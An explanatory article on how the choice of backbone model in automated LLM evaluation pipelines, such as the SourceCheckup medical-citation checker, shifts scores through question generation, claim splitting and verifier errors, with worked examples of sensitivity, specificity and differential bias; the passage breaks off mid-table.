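# How the choice of model inside an automated evaluation pipeline changes its results, and how to test for bias

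## What does an automated evaluation pipeline measure, and where does it use a model?

Large language models (LLMs) write long answers to factual questions, and many link to web pages as sources. A person can check such an answer by looking for each of its claims in the sources, but this is slow and expensive. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) put the cost at $4 for one short machine-written biography, or $26,000 for the 6,500 they wanted to score. Evaluators therefore often use another LLM to do the checking.

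An *evaluation pipeline* is a chain of automated steps that turns a system's answers into a score. The *evaluated system* is the model or product that wrote the answers. The *backbone model* is the language model that carries out one or more of the pipeline's steps. Replacing the backbone can change the score even when the evaluated system stays the same. The backbone is easy to forget because the score appears in a table beside the evaluated system's name.

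### One answer through SourceCheckup

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SourceCheckup, a pipeline that tests whether the linked sources in medical answers support what the answers say. Its underlying model is OpenAI's GPT-4.

Wu and colleagues first downloaded 400 pages from each of three sites: the Mayo Clinic's pages for patients, UpToDate (a reference work for physicians) and r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask doctors medical questions. GPT-4 then wrote one question from each page, 1,200 in all. The researchers instructed it to write questions that make sense without the page and have a straightforward answer in it.

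Five systems being evaluated then answered every question in two or three sentences with links. One answer concerned people with two copies of C282Y, a variant of the HFE gene that can lead to iron overload. A single sentence in it put the share with documented disease at 28.4% for men and 1.2% for women. GPT-4 split that sentence into one statement about men and one about women, repeating the subject in each so that it could stand alone. Wu and colleagues had also instructed GPT-4 to skip remarks about the answer's own limitations. When a system only asked the user for more details, GPT-4 extracted no medical statements.

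Meanwhile, an ordinary program fetched the linked pages. It kept those whose server reported success, stripped out the code, and dropped the about 1% that were too long for GPT-4 to process.

The last step checks each statement against each source, so an answer with M statements and N sources needs M × N checks. For each check, GPT-4 returns "found" or "not found" with a reason, and a statement counts as supported if it is found in at least one source. Suppose the iron answer came with two working links, the first to a page that gives the figure for men and the second to a page about treatment. GPT-4 makes four checks and returns "found" only for the statement about men on the first page. That statement counts as supported, and the statement about women does not.

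Some systems put a footnote after each statement and others listed their links at the end, so Wu and colleagues could not reliably tell which link belonged to which statement. As a compromise, they checked every statement against every source in the same answer. A statement therefore gets credit if any of those sources supports it, and links that support no statement carry no penalty. Of the working links from Claude v2.1, an Anthropic model, 65% supported no statement.

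In this pipeline, GPT-4 wrote the questions (as *question generator*), split the answers into claims (as *parser*), and decided whether the evidence supports each claim (as *verifier*). The design doesn't require the same model for all three tasks, and some pipelines use a model for fewer of them. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) took its questions from existing benchmarks, split the answers into sentences with a conventional program, and used a model only to judge each claim against its source. Changing that model therefore can't affect the questions or how the answers are split. But splitting by sentence also leaves the sentence about iron overload whole, so a single verdict has to cover both percentages.

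### Two support rates

SourceCheckup summarizes the verifier's verdicts in two main numbers. The *statement-level support rate* is the share of extracted statements that the verifier marks as supported. The *response-level support rate* is the share of answers in which the verifier marks every extracted statement as supported. An invented example with three answers of four statements each shows the difference.

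| Answer | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 | Statement 4 | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | supported | supported | supported | supported | yes |
| B | supported | supported | supported | not supported | no |
| C | supported | not supported | supported | not supported | no |

Nine of the twelve statements have support, so the statement-level rate is 9/12, or 75%. Only answer A has support for all its statements, so the response-level rate is 1/3, or 33%. Neither rate determines the other. If the nine supported statements were split four, four and one across the three answers, the statement-level rate would still be 75%, but the response-level rate would be 67%.

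If each answer came with two links, the verifier made 24 decisions to produce these two figures. The backbone also ran three times to write the questions and three times to split the answers, which brings its total to 30 runs, compared with three for the evaluated system.

Pipelines also differ in how they average. SourceCheckup pools all statements from all answers. Min and colleagues instead compute a share for each answer first. For an answer *y* with a list of facts A(*y*) and a body of evidence C,

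f(*y*) = (number of facts in A(*y*) that C supports) / (number of facts in A(*y*)),

and the system's score is the mean of f(*y*) over the answers it did not decline to give. In the invented case both methods yield 75%, since every answer has four statements. They part ways when lengths vary. Take one answer with two statements, both supported, and another with eight, of which two are supported: pooling gives 4/10, or 40%, and averaging by answer gives 62.5%.

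The scores that Wu and colleagues reported are history by now. They collected the answers in January 2024.

| Evaluated system, January 2024 | Working links | Statement-level support | Response-level support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude v2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

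The four systems without web access invented many of their links, so some of their statements had no source page for the verifier to check. Dead links have since become a smaller problem. For 12 of the 14 newer models that Onweller and colleagues tested, more than 94% of links worked, but the sources supported only 39% to 77% of the cited claims from the leading commercial models. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 2024 results, because the questions are different and each claim's own citation has to support it. Onweller and colleagues also do not name the model that gave the verdicts, which makes it hard to judge how much of the range is due to that model.

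### Supported is not the same as true

A high support rate means that the verifier often found the statements in the evidence it received. Wu and colleagues chose to measure support rather than factuality because, they argue, medical experts can disagree about whether a claim is fully factual, while a link that backs the claim lets readers judge the source for themselves. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, also distinguishes factuality (whether the claim is true) from attribution (whether the cited evidence entails it).

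An answer can be correct even when its citations fail to support it, as *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) points out. The figure for women in the iron example, which appears on neither page, may still be right. A wrong answer can also have citations that support it, according to *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). Min and colleagues found a case that could easily produce this result. Wikipedia's text credited the film producer Sajid Nadiadwala with several awards for directing *Kick*, but a table in Wikipedia correctly listed only one. A verifier given only the text would accept the false claim.

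The choice of evidence can even change which summaries score higher. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared summaries by people with summaries by five language models. On SciNews, a dataset where the task invites writers to explain technical terms, the human summaries scored below the models' average when only the original document counted as evidence. The same summaries recovered when outside knowledge also counted. Liu and colleagues attribute this to people more often adding background on purpose, which a check against the document alone treats as an error.

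### A structure that many pipelines share

Before SourceCheckup, FActScore (2023) split biographies into pieces and checked each one against Wikipedia. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, calls the two steps atomic fact generation and atomic fact validation, where an atomic fact is a short statement containing one piece of information. Facts are checked separately because a single verdict on a sentence that mixes supported and unsupported facts would be too lenient or too harsh. In the biographies from ChatGPT, 40% of sentences were mixed in this way.

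Later pipelines kept this structure and changed the parts. SAFE searches the web for each fact. It also rewrites claims that contain vague references and discards those it classifies as irrelevant. According to critics cited in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), this filter discards many claims that SAFE could have checked. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes two attempts to make the process more efficient. FaStFact extracts claims from larger chunks of text and skips some searches when the model's confidence is already high. VeriFastScore trains one small model to extract and verify claims in roughly a single pass, so users can't replace the parser while keeping the verifier.

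### What the doctors checked

Wu and colleagues had practising US doctors check each of GPT-4's three jobs. One doctor read 100 randomly sampled questions next to their source pages and judged all 100 sound. To check the parser, a doctor compared 330 extracted statements with the answers to 72 questions. All 330 were in the answers, and GPT-4 had missed six others. That is a good result, but the comparison didn't test whether GPT-4 cut the text into pieces of the right size. A parser that left the two iron percentages in one statement would also have passed, but it would have produced fewer statements and so a smaller denominator for the statement-level rate.

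Wu and colleagues examined the verifier most closely. Three doctors looked at 284 pairs of statement and source and recorded whether GPT-4's verdict was right. GPT-4 agreed with the individual doctors on 85%, 88% and 81% of the pairs, just under 85% on average. Any two doctors agreed with each other 85.2% of the time on average, so GPT-4 agreed with a doctor about as often as another doctor did, which is roughly what Wu and colleagues conclude. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the doctors on 88.0% of the pairs, but this higher figure doesn't show that it beat the doctors, because a majority of three is steadier than any one of its members and so easier to agree with.

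The test's design limits how far that result generalises. The doctors were grading GPT-4's verdicts, which may have nudged them towards agreement. All 284 pairs came from answers GPT-4 gave without web search to questions from the Mayo Clinic and r/AskDocs; the test left out the more technical UpToDate questions. Wu and colleagues added 100 pairs from Claude v2.1 to see whether GPT-4 favoured its own answers. They also gave the doctors 110 pairs from GPT-4 with web search that the verifier had rejected, and the doctors upheld 105 of the rejections. This second check covered only rejections, so it could not reveal wrong acceptances.

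### Why the result does not carry over to another backbone

These percentages are all for one version of GPT-4, gpt-4-1106-preview, used with particular prompts on particular texts. Another model could do equally well on the same tests and still give different answers.

Two question generators can both write sound questions, but one can write much harder ones, and a doctor who checks that questions fit their pages would not notice the difference. Difficulty affects the results a great deal. The response-level rate of GPT-4 with web search was close to 80% on questions from the Mayo Clinic and around 30% on those from r/AskDocs.

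A verifier's agreement rate does not distinguish between wrongly accepting a claim and wrongly rejecting one. An 88% agreement rate on 284 pairs leaves about 34 disagreements. If one verifier made all of its errors by accepting too much and another by rejecting too much, both would have 88% agreement, but their support rates on those pairs would differ by 24 percentage points. Real models can differ by a similar amount. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same prompts and the same 624 pairs of claim and source. GPT-5.4-mini passed 49.2% of the pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 28.4%.

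Anyone who wants to run SourceCheckup again needs a new backbone, because the original, gpt-4-1106-preview, is no longer available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists it among the models the company shut down on March 26, 2026. OpenAI recommended GPT-5 as one replacement, but the August 2025 version of GPT-5 is due to shut down on December 11, 2026. The doctors' 88% doesn't measure how a new backbone would judge the same pairs.

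## How can the score change when the answers do not?

Suppose an evaluator saves one system's answers and runs them through a pipeline twice, changing only the verifier. One run gives a support rate of 69.5% and the other 60.4%. The nine-point difference comes entirely from the verifiers' mistakes, and a short formula predicts it.

### Two kinds of mistake

A verifier can reject a claim that the source supports, or accept one that the source doesn't support. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of truly supported claims that it accepts, and *specificity* (Sp) is the share of truly unsupported claims that it rejects. If p is the true support rate, then on average

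observed rate = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Se × p is the share of claims that the verifier accepts correctly, and the rest of the formula is the share it accepts by mistake. The formula comes from medical screening, where tests also miss some cases and raise some false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers. "True" here means what human readers would decide, which is a simplification because the doctors who checked SourceCheckup did not always agree.

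Here are two invented verifiers at work on 1,000 claims, of which 700 have support:

| | Lenient verifier (Se 0.95, Sp 0.90) | Strict verifier (Se 0.85, Sp 0.97) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts, of 700 supported claims | 665 | 595 |
| Accepts, of 300 unsupported claims | 30 | 9 |
| Observed support rate | 69.5% | 60.4% |
| Wrong verdicts | 65 | 114 |

The strict verifier is plausible. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 for GPT-5.4 on a different yes-or-no task, deciding whether pairs of review comments were similar.

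The lenient verifier made 65 mistakes, but its score of 69.5% is close to the true rate because its 35 wrong rejections nearly cancel its 30 wrong acceptances. Lee and colleagues show that for any imperfect verifier there is one true rate at which the two kinds of mistake cancel exactly, (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp). Below that rate the score is too high, and above it too low. The crossover is at 66.7% for the lenient verifier and 16.7% for the strict one, so which verifier gives the more accurate score depends on the system being scored. For a weaker system with a true rate of 30%, the strict verifier would be closer, reporting 27.6% compared with the lenient one's 35.5%.

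### Errors that both systems share

Now let one verifier score two systems, A and B, with true support rates pA and pB. If its sensitivity and specificity are the same for both, subtracting one observed rate from the other removes the constant 1 − Sp and leaves

observed gap = (Se + Sp − 1) × (pA − pB)

Statisticians call the factor Se + Sp − 1 Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts supported and unsupported claims equally often. When it is between 0 and 1, the better system still leads on average, but by a smaller margin. In a *common shift* like this one, the scores move because of error rates that are the same for every evaluated system.

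| | True rate | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 70.0% | 69.5% | 60.4% |
| System B | 60.0% | 61.0% | 52.2% |
| Gap | 10.0 points | 8.5 points | 8.2 points |

The two verifiers' scores differ by about nine points on each system, but the gap between the systems is nearly the same under both. To compare the systems, both scores have to come from the same verifier. If A's strict score (60.4%) is compared with B's lenient one (61.0%), the worse system, B, appears to lead. A paper can make this mistake if it copies a rival's published score and runs only its own system.

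Chance can also reverse the order of two closely matched systems, and this is more likely when the gap between them is smaller. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared three LLM judges with software tests on 20 pairs of successive coding-agent versions. The judges ranked the two versions in the wrong order in 11 of the 60 comparisons (18%). Simulated judges that treated every agent's work on a given task alike did so slightly more often (21%). So a reversed pair is not, on its own, evidence that a verifier's error rates depend on the system.

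The overall index can also understate the shrinkage. Li points out that when two agents attempt the same tasks, only tasks that exactly one of them solves contribute to the gap. On a set of web-agent runs, the judges' index was 0.55 on those tasks and 0.67 on the rest. Selection effects may explain some of that difference, but an evaluator who measures a verifier on all tasks could still overestimate how well it performs on the ones that decide the comparison.

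### Errors that differ between systems

If the verifier's errors differ between systems, the comparison itself can go wrong. This is *differential bias*. Giving each system its own error rates adds two terms:

observed gap = (SeB + SpB − 1) × (pA − pB) + (SeA − SeB) × pA − (SpA − SpB) × (1 − pA)

The order reverses when the added terms favour B by more than A's shrunken lead. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives the example of a product update that raises the true pass rate from 63% to 65%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, so the 2-point gain should appear as 1.7 points. But if its sensitivity is 0.87 on the new version's outputs, the measured pass rate loses another 1.95 points, and the gain becomes a drop of 0.25 points. Testing on more tasks doesn't help, because it makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error. The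 same loss of sensitivity would not reverse a 10-point gain, so close comparisons are most at risk.

A single accuracy figure can hide large differences in a scorer's errors between groups. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) studied an automatic scorer that flagged made-up claims in answers to six types of prompt. Its overall F1 (a standard summary of accuracy) was 0.916, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% for one prompt type to 33.3% for another. With only 48 answers per type, chance may explain some of that range. Whatever the sample, the error in a comparison between two groups equals the difference between their net errors (wrong acceptances minus wrong rejections, as a share of all items). Small net errors in opposite directions therefore distort a comparison more than large, equal ones in the same direction, which cancel out.

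A verifier can affect how systems compare even if it favours neither and has no information about which system wrote an answer. Suppose a verifier often misses figures in tables. It accepts 95% of supported claims that rest on running text but only 75% of those that rest on tables, and it wrongly accepts 5% of unsupported claims of either kind. For both kinds, 70% of system A's claims are supported, compared with 65% of system B's. However, 80% of A's claims rest on tables, compared with 20% of B's.

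| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True support rate | 70.0% | 65.0% |
| Observed, text claims | 68.0% | 63.5% |
| Observed, table claims | 54.0% | 50.5% |
| Observed, all claims | 56.8% | 60.9% |

A scores higher on both text claims and table claims but lower overall, because a larger share of its claims are table claims, which score lower than text claims. The verifier treats every table claim the same way, regardless of its source.

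Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, prove a general version of this for AI agents. If a judge's accuracy varies with the kind of work, and the agents produce different mixes of work, the judge's average error rate will differ between agents even when it is not given their names. They cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges, two of them labelled GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (models from 2024), recognized 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun that analysis, and they caution that length alone may not be the cause.

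Mix is only part of the cause. In Li's coding-agent data, differences in which tasks the versions solved, together with ordinary shrinkage, accounted for errors of 3.5 points on average, and a remainder specific to the agents accounted for 6.4. The judges accepted more of the stronger agents' failed patches, perhaps because those failures look more like successes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an opposite pattern, in which judges that use their own answers as the key overrate weaker models because they accept wrong answers that match their own mistakes. A verifier given a source page has less need to rely on its own answer, so this effect may be smaller in a pipeline like SourceCheckup.

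Such errors can change real rankings. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that on a set of biology questions, one model was truly 4.8 points ahead, but both judges put it more than 11 points behind. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) found that rank correlation with human votes ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, depending on which of five models was the judge.

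### How scoring rules magnify errors

The response-level support rate is harsher than counting each verdict once, as we have so far, because a single wrong rejection fails the whole answer. If an answer has six claims, all truly supported, and the verifier's errors are independent, the answer passes with probability 0.95^6 = 0.74 under the lenient verifier and 0.85^6 = 0.38 under the strict one. A 10-point difference in sensitivity therefore produces a 36-point difference in the score.

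Wrong acceptances rarely make up for this. If one of the six claims lacks support, a verifier passes the answer only when it wrongly accepts that claim and correctly accepts the other five. This happens 8% of the time with the lenient verifier and about 1% with the strict one.

Response-level scoring can also turn a common shift into differential bias. Wu and colleagues extracted an average of 6.2 statements per answer from GPT-4 with web search and 2.6 from Gemini Pro. If two systems make only supported statements, one writing six per answer and the other three, the strict verifier passes 38% of the longer answers and 61% of the shorter ones, even though its sensitivity is the same for both. So equal error rates preserve the order of systems on the statement-level rate, but not necessarily on the response-level rate.

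Checking each claim against several sources can instead raise the score, because a claim counts as supported if the verifier accepts any one of them. Suppose an unsupported claim comes with four irrelevant links, and the verifier wrongly accepts each one independently 5% of the time. The probability that the claim counts as supported is then 1 − 0.95^4, or 18.5%. With two links, close to the average in SourceCheckup, it is just under 10%. A system can therefore raise its score by adding irrelevant links.

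The same kind of rule can hide a large difference between systems. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) compares versions of a code-writing model that get credit if any of 128 attempts succeeds. Running the code showed a 15.9-point difference between the base model and a further-trained version. An LLM judge, which approved many programs that weren't valid code, showed a 0.7-point difference.

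All these calculations assume independent errors, which is unlikely. If a web page turns into garbled text, the verifier may miss every claim that relies on it. Likewise, a vaguely worded claim may seem to match several irrelevant pages. A beta-binomial model, which lets the verifier's error rate vary from one answer to the next around the same average, shows how much this matters:

| Correlation between errors | Six supported claims, Se 0.95: answer passes | Six supported claims, Se 0.85: answer passes | Four irrelevant sources, 5% error each: claim accepted |
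|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 38% | 18.5% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 53% | 14.4% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 68% | 10.1% |
| 1 | 95% | 85% | 5.0% |

Correlation weakens both kinds of magnification. It doesn't change the average share of supported claims that the verifier accepts, so two verifiers with a sensitivity of 0.85 could agree on the statement-level rate and still report 38% and 68% at the response level if their errors are correlated to different degrees. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) used this model to predict majority votes among repeated runs of one judge and came within two percentage points. It estimated correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts on the same item, but errors on six different claims are probably less correlated.

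### How errors pass between stages

The verifier works on the output of the earlier stages. An error at one stage that affects the final score or ranking is called *downstream bias*.

A new question generator changes the items. Harder questions can lower the true support rate p, so the score falls even if every verdict is right. They can also lead to different kinds of claims, such as more figures from tables, which can change the verifier's average sensitivity and specificity.

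A new parser changes the denominator. If it leaves the iron-overload sentence whole and the source supports only the figure for men, the sentence should score zero out of one instead of one out of two. But a verifier that accepts partial evidence will give it one out of one, so a mistake that began with the parser shows up in the verdict. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes this as a recurring error in which the model treated a multi-part statement as one unit and accepted it on partial evidence.

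Sensitivity and specificity are therefore properties of the parser and verifier combined. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites earlier findings that the way claims are split affects the results, and that some verifiers benefit more than others. Omissions can be rare. In a hand check of 410 extracted claims, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports three missing. Another 13 were accurate but made no sense without the surrounding text, so a verifier that sees only the claim could easily misjudge them.

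The parser can also remove a whole answer. Wu and colleagues got at least one usable statement from 1,193 of the 1,200 answers by GPT-4 with web search, but from only 1,029 of Gemini Pro's. Counting the missing answers as failures, instead of leaving them out of the denominator, affects Gemini Pro's score far more than GPT-4's.

A new verifier changes the verdicts, and sometimes it gives no usable verdict. Many pipelines need output in a fixed format, and some count anything else as "unsupported". If the lenient verifier returned unusable output for 5% of claims in such a pipeline, equally often for supported and unsupported claims, the score would fall from 69.5% to 66.0%. If long source pages caused most of the failures, systems that cite long pages would lose more.

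How often a judge's output is unreadable or missing depends on the model and the setup. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives unreadable output a failing score, but found none in 72,620 judgments. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), fewer than 0.01% of the open-ended grading calls needed more tolerant parsing. In Li's study, an outage stopped one judge, Claude Opus 5.5, from returning verdicts after 87.5% of the coding items, and Li left it out of the main analysis. Counting the missing verdicts as rejections would have cut that judge's pass rate by roughly an eighth.

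Rules for handling failed outputs affect scores in different ways. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for reviewing formalized mathematics, leaves failed outputs out of precision and recall but keeps them in the denominator of accuracy, so they lower only accuracy. In a debate experiment by Yang and colleagues, an unreadable first verdict defaulted to a vote for answer A. They had not saved the raw outputs, so they could not tell how much of the change in scores came from that default.

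### How errors hide each other

Errors at two stages can cancel. In the earlier example with the lenient and strict verifiers, the system had 70 supported claims out of 100. Suppose a new parser skips 14 of the 30 unsupported claims, perhaps because they are vague and it misclassifies them as remarks that don't need checking. That leaves 86 claims, 70 of them supported.

| | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
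|---|---|---|
| Complete parser | 69.5% | 60.4% |
| Parser that skips 14 unsupported claims | 79.2% | 69.7% |

On its own, switching from the complete parser to the new one adds almost ten points to the score, while switching from the lenient verifier to the strict one removes nine. An evaluator who makes both changes sees the score go only from 69.5% to 69.7%, because the two effects nearly cancel, and could wrongly conclude that the backbone hardly matters.

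The cancellation also does not carry over to other systems. If a system has a true support rate of 40% and the new parser skips the same proportion of its unsupported claims, the same two changes raise its score from 44.0% to 48.6%. The stronger system's lead falls from 25.5 points to 21.1, although its own score barely changes.

Errors can also partly cancel within a single stage. Across Li's 60 comparisons, the judges' differential errors favoured the newer agent by an average of 6.8 points, but shrinkage of the true gap offset about 4 of those points, leaving a net error of 2.8.

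## What happens when a different model writes the questions or splits the answers into claims?

The pipeline chooses the questions and decides which parts of the answers count as claims before the verifier checks anything. A change to either step can change the score, even if the verifier makes no mistakes.

### What a question generator changes

Using a different model to write the questions can change their difficulty, topics, and wording, and whether a system can answer them at all.

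In SourceCheckup's January 2024 results, response-level support for GPT-4 with web search was near 80% on Mayo Clinic questions and about 30% on r/AskDocs questions. This gap shows that the questions matter a lot, but it doesn't show the effect of changing the model that writes them, because GPT-4 wrote both sets from different pages. Wu and colleagues explain that a single source can often answer a Mayo Clinic question, while the Reddit questions are more open-ended and often need several. They also suggest that patients' posts may contain false premises, which models tend to affirm. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because the response-level rate penalizes longer answers and the systems did worse on the question sets that produced more statements per question.

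A generator could create a similar contrast from a single set of pages by writing questions about either a simple fact from each page or a difficult case. Suppose system A's true support rate is 80% on simple lookup questions and 30% on open-ended ones, while system B's rates are 70% and 45%.

| Questions written by the generator | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 75% lookup, 25% open-ended | 67.5% | 63.8% |
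| 25% lookup, 75% open-ended | 42.5% | 51.3% |

The ranking reverses even though every verdict is correct, because the two generators wrote different kinds of questions and the systems are good at different things. An evaluator who sees a reversal after changing the generator needs to check which set of questions is closer to what real users ask.

Small differences in a generator's instructions can also change how difficult the test is, and by different amounts for different models. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), three models wrote texts for translation tests. When the models also had to write a reference translation, they produced texts that were easier to translate. On texts in Bemba, a language spoken mainly in Zambia, the error score for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 8.49 to 2.73, while the score for Claude Opus 4 fell only from 4.07 to 3.89.

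Some questions can't be answered as written. In SourceCheckup, one system replied by asking for "the document" that described treatments for bacterial sinusitis. GPT-4 had apparently written a question that referred to its source page, which the system couldn't see. The reply contained no medical statements, so it wasn't counted in the statement-level rate. A doctor had approved all 100 sampled questions, but this kind of mistake is easy to miss with the source page at hand.

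Systems can also rank differently on machine-written questions than on human-written ones. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compared five language models in systems that search a document collection before answering, using the same search settings for each. The rankings on the two kinds of questions differed substantially, and on some measures were closer to reversed than to identical. But each comparison used only about 100 questions, so chance could have changed the order of models with similar scores.

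### Do models do better on questions they wrote?

They often do, but the largest advantage in the best-controlled experiment came from the answer key and not from the questions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, had seven models from 2024 and early 2025 write tests in maths and language understanding. Because some tests are harder than others, they compared each model with a set of reference models on the same test:

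relative score = model's score / average score of the reference models

self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on a human-written test

The average self-bias was 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding, or about 6 and 3.5 percentage points on a test where the reference models average 60%.

Yuan and colleagues then estimated the effects of three possible causes separately. To isolate wording, they had each model paraphrase human-written questions and kept the human answer key. To isolate the answer key, they kept the human questions and used the model's own answers as the key. To isolate the choice of questions, they took the model's questions and had another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, reword and answer them in place of humans.

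| Cause of the advantage | Maths | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |

A model that makes the same mistake when it writes the key and when it takes the test gets credit for a wrong answer. This happens often enough to matter, since o3-mini judged about 12% of the answers in the keys to be wrong. That cause doesn't apply to SourceCheckup, because its generator writes no answer key. The other two causes add up to about 0.045 in maths and 0.014 in language understanding.

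Reference answers have a similar effect in open-ended tests. *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (2026) scores Khmer answers by comparing them with references that several models wrote. Replacing the references from a model's own family lowered its score by about 0.03 to 0.05, while replacing those from another family changed scores by less than 0.01.

In the translation experiment, Xu and colleagues had three models write tests and translate all of them, then scored the translations with a quality metric unrelated to the models. Each model ranked slightly better on the tests it had written. In the three-model ranking for translation into English from four less common languages, the advantage was 0.12 places for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.24 for GPT-4.1 and 0.09 for Claude Opus 4. It was larger, at 0.26 to 0.55 places, when the model that wrote the test also judged the translations.

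Xu and colleagues attribute much of this advantage to repetitive writing. In Bemba and Aymara, each model reused its own stock phrases, and 22% of Gemini's texts were repetitive enough to count as degenerate. A model seems to handle its own odd phrasing better than other models do. All three models had a smaller advantage on the 50 most varied of 200 texts than on the 50 least varied. When the models wrote the test texts in English, the advantage from test writing disappeared for Gemini and GPT-4.1, but Claude's barely changed, at 0.08 places. These results are partly reassuring for pipelines in English, but less so for evaluations in languages that models write poorly.

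*RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark of how well LLMs judge conversations, found a similar result with newer models. It replaced GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 as the model that writes the tests, and kept the source documents, prompts and quality checks the same. The two resulting leaderboards of 21 judges had a rank correlation of 0.917. The correlation rose to 0.979 when the two test-writing models were left out, so much of the change in ranking involved them.

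Averages can hide large effects on individual models. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) tests agents on tasks that use live software tools and were written by models from several families. On average, models scored only 0.5 points higher on tasks from their own family, but GPT-5.4-mini scored 28.2 points higher and MiniMax-M3 scored 19.0 points lower. GLM-5.1 scored 71.9 on its own family's tasks and 46.4 on the rest, which lifted its overall score to 50.3. Without that boost, it would be level with the third-placed model instead of clearly ahead of it. Some of these gaps may arise because some families write easier tasks, which raise every model's score. Excluding each model's own-family tasks from its score left the overall ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.997.

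*Beyond Reactivity* (2025) has the same problem, more severely. GPT-5 scored 0.951 and 0.882 on finding relevant information in data from two other GPT models, but only 0.564 in data from Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was the only model in the comparison, so the gap could be a strong family effect, or Claude's data could simply have been harder. GPT-5 completed only slightly more tasks from start to finish in one of the GPT datasets than in Claude's (30.2% versus 26.4%), a difference of two tasks with 53 in each dataset.

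Three other benchmarks report no systematic advantage for models from the question writer's family. *DevBench* (2026), a coding benchmark, has the best evidence. It used 684 candidate tasks from each of three 2024 models and a regression that controlled for each evaluated model's ability and for which model wrote the task. The same-family effect was small and not statistically significant. *RoleConflictBench* (2025) bases its conclusion on Gemini 2.5 Flash ranking first whether GPT-4.1 or Gemini wrote the scenarios. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) cites Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, ranking first on a test written by GPT-4o. These last two results only rule out an advantage large enough to change the winner, because the question writer's family could gain several points on the top model without overtaking it.

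### One medical sentence, split four ways

The parser determines what the support rate counts. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) studied this with answers to patients' questions from r/AskDocs. A doctor had written the original answers, and Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, had rewritten them in friendlier language.

In one case, the doctor wrote that for a rare or unusual test the patient would be better off seeing a specialist, and that a primary care doctor might not feel comfortable ordering or interpreting it. The chatbot wrote that if the tests are rare or uncommon, "they" may recommend a specialist more familiar with such tests. Here are four ways to split the chatbot's sentence, with illustrative verdicts from a verifier that compares each claim with the doctor's text and requires explicit support.

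| Split | Supported claims | Support rate |
|---|---|---|
| One claim: if a test is rare, the doctor may recommend a specialist | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| The same claim, plus "specialists are more familiar with these tests" | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| "The tests are rare"; "The tests are uncommon"; "They may recommend that you see a specialist" | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| No claims, because the parser treats the sentence as advice | 0 of 0 | none |

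The third split is real output from GPT-4o-mini, using the prompt from FActScore, which Min and colleagues designed for biographies. The chatbot said what to do if the tests were rare, not that they were rare, so it loses credit for two claims it didn't make. The remaining claim omits the condition, so a strict verifier might reject it too.

Splitting can also raise the rate. Another chatbot answer said that most surgeons recommend four to eight weeks off from physically demanding jobs, such as massage therapy, after removal of a ganglion cyst. The parser split this into two claims, one about the recommendation and one that physically demanding jobs include massage therapy. The verifier rejected the first because the retrieved studies didn't contain the recommendation. If it accepts the trivial second claim, the sentence scores 50% instead of 0%.

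### Faulty claims

Huang and colleagues sort parsing errors into seven classes. The seventh is omission, where the parser misses a claim. Two annotators looked for the other six in claims that three methods extracted from three chatbot answers.

| Fault | What is wrong with the claim | FActScore, 75 claims | MedScore, 39 claims | VeriScore, 10 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable | It reports a private event or sympathy: "I spoke to your doctor" | 21 | 6 | 0 |
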